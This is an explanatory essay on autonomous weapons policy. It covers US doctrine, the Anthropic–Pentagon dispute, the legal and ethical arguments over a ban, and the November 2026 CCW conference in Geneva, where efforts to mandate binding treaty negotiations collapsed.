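The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Small Wars Journal criticises it for not making clear what counts as appropriate, particularly when an enemy is jamming communications.

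Horowitz told Schneider that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields these weapons. It doesn't require a human to approve each attack, though people often think it does. Human responsibility for an attack comes from separate guidance on the use of force, which is tied to the laws of war. Commanders must observe distinction and proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military gain. These duties apply equally to autonomous weapons and "a bow and arrow".

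Schneider asked what use the rules were under a defence secretary who might ignore them. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. His reply is only partly convincing, because autonomous weapons would reduce the number of willing soldiers needed to carry out an unlawful order, which is what Walsh and Aguirre fear.

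The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about similar doubts. The company wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California found one of the government's two designations of Anthropic to be unconstitutional retaliation, and that in September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

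The dispute has little to do with small attack drones. Horowitz says Anthropic's position was that large language models aren't reliable enough to control weapons, and he agrees. As far as he knows, the Pentagon wasn't asking to use them that way. A drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio also can't depend on a model in a distant data centre.

American spending on autonomy is rising steeply. In April 2026 US Southern Command, which oversees operations in most of Latin America, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) lists the new command's future equipment as "autonomous, semiautonomous and unmanned platforms", so "autonomous" in its name also covers remotely piloted drones. The command's tasks include fighting drug cartels and responding to natural disasters.

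About a week later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which would answer to one of the military's main unified commands. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports a request of about $54 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which had previously received roughly $226 million. *Autonomous Warfare*, a page by the Pentagon's innovation unit (DIU), refers to the new command's "recent creation". The April announcement shows that the United States is investing in unmanned warfare on a very large scale. It doesn't show that the country has sent drones to hunt people without approval, though Founders Pledge took it to mean that "slaughterbots" had become a permanent part of conflict.

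### Killing outside war

Campaigners most fear the misuse of autonomous weapons for an assassination or a massacre away from any battlefield. Founders Pledge had cited a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025. The question resolved "no" in January 2025. Founders Pledge calls this "a close one" because it regards slaughterbots as a regular feature of the war in Ukraine. That overstates how close it was, since most of Ukraine's AI drones attack targets chosen by a pilot.

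In 2026, Metaculus forecasters nevertheless gave a 75% chance that such weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. There is little history to base this number on, so it is best treated as an informed guess that the technology will spread. The outcome may also depend on what counts as a military conflict. If Southern Command's new unit ever killed people with autonomous drones in an operation against a cartel, Metaculus would have to decide whether that operation was part of a military conflict.

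## Should autonomous weapons be banned, and what have governments agreed?

One argument for a treaty banning autonomous weapons is that they would make mass killing cheap, as Russell and Walsh fear. But much of the debate is about ordinary wars, and whether a machine can follow the rules that bind soldiers.

### Can a machine follow the laws of war?

Human Rights Watch made the legal case for a ban in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, which often depends on judging people's intentions because many fighters wear no uniform. The report gives the example of a frightened mother running towards her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear, but a machine might detect only a person running and two weapons.

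Proportionality may be even harder, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage can change within minutes. Destroying a bridge gives a large military advantage while an enemy column is approaching it, but much less once the column has crossed.

The strength of this objection depends on where the weapon operates and what it attacks. A weapon that hunts people in a town will constantly encounter civilians, while one that hunts warships far out at sea rarely will. The objection therefore supports limits on places and targets better than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2012, but the Russian V2U drones that apparently picked out people at a market suggest that armies won't necessarily wait until the software is good enough.

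People make these mistakes too. Larry Lewis, who had led studies of civilian casualties for the US military, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2020 that AI could prevent some of them. In the more than 1,000 incidents he drew on, soldiers often mistook civilians for fighters or didn't know that civilians were near the target. Software that watches for both errors without getting tired could plausibly save lives.

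Lewis's method is good at finding where people fail, but it can't show how often a machine would have done better, because no machine faced the same decisions and a machine might make errors that no soldier would. Most of the benefit also doesn't require an autonomous weapon, since software could warn a pilot that a child has walked into view, or block the shot, while a person still decides whether to attack. Lewis's evidence is a strong argument against banning all use of AI in targeting, but a much weaker one for letting a weapon attack without a person's approval.

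### Who is responsible for an unlawful killing?

A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian, but Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that if an autonomous weapon did the killing, there might be nobody to hold legally responsible. The machine can't stand trial. A commander is usually liable for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it, which is hard to prove when the weapon's behaviour surprised everyone. The programmer didn't intend the killing, and American law gives military contractors considerable protection from lawsuits.

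Defenders of the weapons reply that somebody always decides to launch them, and Horowitz points out that commanders have the same duties whatever weapon they use. This argument is convincing for a commander who releases a drone over a crowded market knowing that it can't recognise civilians, but less so for one who used a tested weapon as instructed and got a very unlikely result. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so it might not convict even a careless commander.

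Governments could narrow this gap without a ban. They could make commanders criminally liable for recklessness, require that weapons record each attack, and pay compensation without waiting for a conviction. These measures would not help the victims of a government that refuses to investigate itself, but victims of conventional weapons face the same problem.

### Human dignity

In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on countries to pause work on these weapons. One of his concerns was that a machine cannot appreciate the value of the life it ends. On this view, handing the decision to software wrongs the victim even if the victim is a lawful target and the software makes no mistake. Many campaigners consider this objection fundamental because better engineering can't resolve it.

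It is also hard to say what makes an autonomous weapon uniquely degrading. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. Someone can consistently object to all three, but that isn't an objection to autonomy specifically.

The philosopher Leonard Kahn took up this difficulty in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect for Human Dignity* (2022). Kahn accepts that dignity is at stake but rejects what he calls "prohibitionism", partly because its supporters can't agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons share and that always violates dignity. Under the minimum standard set by his alternative, "restrictionism", an attack in a just war must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from noncombatants, not harm noncombatants intentionally, and minimise incidental harm to them. A machine that acts as a responsible soldier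 would act meets this standard, but Kahn leaves open whether any machine can do so.

This turns a dispute about dignity into one about performance, which people could at least test. Someone who thinks a human must make the decision will say that Kahn hasn't addressed their objection. Probably no argument can settle this, but governments don't need one to write a treaty if they can agree on limits for other reasons.

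### Would a ban work?

Campaigners often cite chemical weapons as a precedent for a ban. They are cheap and simple enough for many countries to make, yet nearly every country has joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. Syria's government still used them, but an army can't openly buy them from an arms company, and using them carries a heavy stigma. Another precedent is the CCW's own ban on lasers designed to blind people, which governments adopted in 1995, before anyone had used the weapons in war.

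Paul Scharre, the critic of "Slaughterbots", studied the history of such bans in his book *Army of None* (2018). He concluded that a ban's success depends on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it is, and how many countries have to cooperate. Chemical weapons are horrible and not very useful against troops with masks, so a ban on them is more likely to succeed. A more discouraging example is the rule governments agreed on between the world wars that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Obeying the rule made submarines far less effective, and the main naval powers abandoned it in the Second World War.

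A ban on autonomous drones seems closer to a ban on submarines than to one on poison gas, because armies have strong reasons to want the drones. Even an established ban can weaken when a country feels threatened. ThePrint noted in March 2026 that European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia. Countries willing to take back landmines would probably not give up a weapon they expected to need more.

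Cheating on a ban is another worry, especially for people who, like Robert Marks, expect adversaries to build the weapons anyway. Compliance is hard to check because a drone with terminal guidance may have the same hardware as one that chooses its own targets. An inspector could see a drone's radio but not whether anyone used it to approve an attack. Inspectors would sometimes have evidence, such as the V2U's lack of a radio, but only after an army had used the weapon.

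These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty would keep autonomous weapons out of a major war, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could make them harder to buy. Russell's proposal to check bulk buyers of quadcopters doesn't require inspecting anyone's software, and such checks would affect a terrorist group without a factory more than the Russian army. A treaty could therefore help prevent the massacres that Russell and Walsh feared even if it failed to restrain the countries that worry generals.

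Opponents of a treaty also say it would be redundant because existing law already forbids attacks on civilians. The law does forbid them, and prosecutors can use it. But it doesn't specify how well a commander must understand a weapon's software, or how long the weapon may search before someone has to check on it. New rules could specify both, though they would do little to restrain a government that already ignores existing law.

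### Limits instead of a total ban

Most treaty proposals now would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban those whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions could limit the kinds of target, and where and how long the weapons may operate.

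This approach would allow most missile defences but prohibit the drone in Piper's scenario. It also partly answers the objection that autonomous weapons are useful, because an army could keep weapons that attack tanks, radars or other drones. The hardest cases would be attacks on vehicles with soldiers inside, and weapons that an army could switch between kinds of target with a software update.

The restrictions are meant to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British advocacy group, popularised in 2013. A weapon could meet this standard without a human in the loop to approve each target. A person who understands the weapon and confines it to a small area for ten minutes may have more control than someone who approves a target every few seconds from a screen. The disagreement is over how much understanding, confinement and supervision is enough.

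Diplomats have never agreed to make the phrase a legal standard. According to ThePrint, the draft they discussed in 2026 called instead for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Some delegates found even that wording too strong. In a United Nations transcript from September, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control of a weapon.

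### From principles to a draft

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. When Piper's article came out in 2019, about 30 countries wanted a ban, by Human Rights Watch's count. China said it favoured a ban on using the weapons but not on developing them. The United States, Russia, Britain, Israel, South Korea and Australia were among the countries that opposed a new treaty.

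In November 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible because accountability can't pass to a machine, and governments developing new weapons should consider the risk that terrorists will get them. That risk is close to the fear behind "Slaughterbots". But the principles aren't binding and don't ban anything, so countries with opposite views on a treaty could accept them all.

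In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it and Russia voted against. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, so supporting the resolution did not commit any government to a treaty.

A month earlier, CCW members had given their expert group the new task of drafting "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work*, an account by the campaign-linked monitor Automated Decision Research (2026). The group could draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

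The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is close to the usual one but excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. The definition would therefore probably exclude Ukraine's drones with terminal guidance, but it would cover the V2U.

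Under the report, governments should also keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the targets, duration and area of their operations, be able to stop them where feasible, and have safeguards against automation bias. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

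### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but by the time the conference opened he could realistically ask only for negotiations to start. He urged delegates to work towards an agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026).

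Supporters had reason to be hopeful. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW has 128 members.

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus cast the five votes against in October, and China abstained. The United States had voted differently in 2023, though the new text asked for much more than the old one.

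American diplomats explained their position in a paper dated 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. They preferred a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. They also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is fair, since a treaty that described the drones of 2026 in detail would become outdated. But a treaty could set general duties and leave the technical details to an annex that is easier to change.

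The Americans also wanted five more years. Bonnie Docherty, a senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, dismissed that timetable. She had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and said countries can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
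| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

France and Germany's position is not entirely clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, lists them among 50 countries that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), based on the Guardian's report of 21 November, says both preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have supported negotiations while hoping for a weaker agreement, or one of the lists may be wrong.

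Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the judgements are partisan, but the account is specific about the sequence of drafts.

Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday night its supporters began to make concessions, and the "protocol" became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty.

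Russia reportedly objected even to that. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions Guterres had asked for were gone. The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning.

Because the CCW decides by consensus, a single member can block an agreement that everyone else wants. The majority had to choose between a text Russia would accept and no text, and each concession made the next draft easier to weaken. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept. Russia seems to have been responsible for the last weakening of the text. But the United States also opposed a mandate for a binding treaty, so the majority would probably not have got that mandate even without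 Russia's opposition.

### A collapse or an advance?

Under the adopted mandate, the expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It must consider how existing law applies, what would help countries follow it, and whether the law needs further development. In 2028 the group must also agree by consensus on a recommendation about the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a "binding protocol".

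People who called this progress were comparing it with the 2023 mandate. The group can now write the instrument itself instead of a list of elements, and a binding protocol remains possible. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

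The Guardian's "collapse" referred to the failed attempt to start treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are accurate, but the pessimistic one is a better guide to what happens next. A drafting group that needs Russian and American consent to recommend a binding protocol is unlikely to recommend one in 2028 unless one of those governments changes its policy.

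Løvold concluded that countries serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments that couldn't get what they wanted in the CCW negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty outside it, where no opponent had a veto. A treaty on autonomous weapons made that way could be much stricter, but it would bind only the countries that joined. 日本時事新聞 points out that this would leave Japan under obligations that North Korea, Russia and China didn't share. The CCW's expert group begins its next meeting on 1 March 2027.
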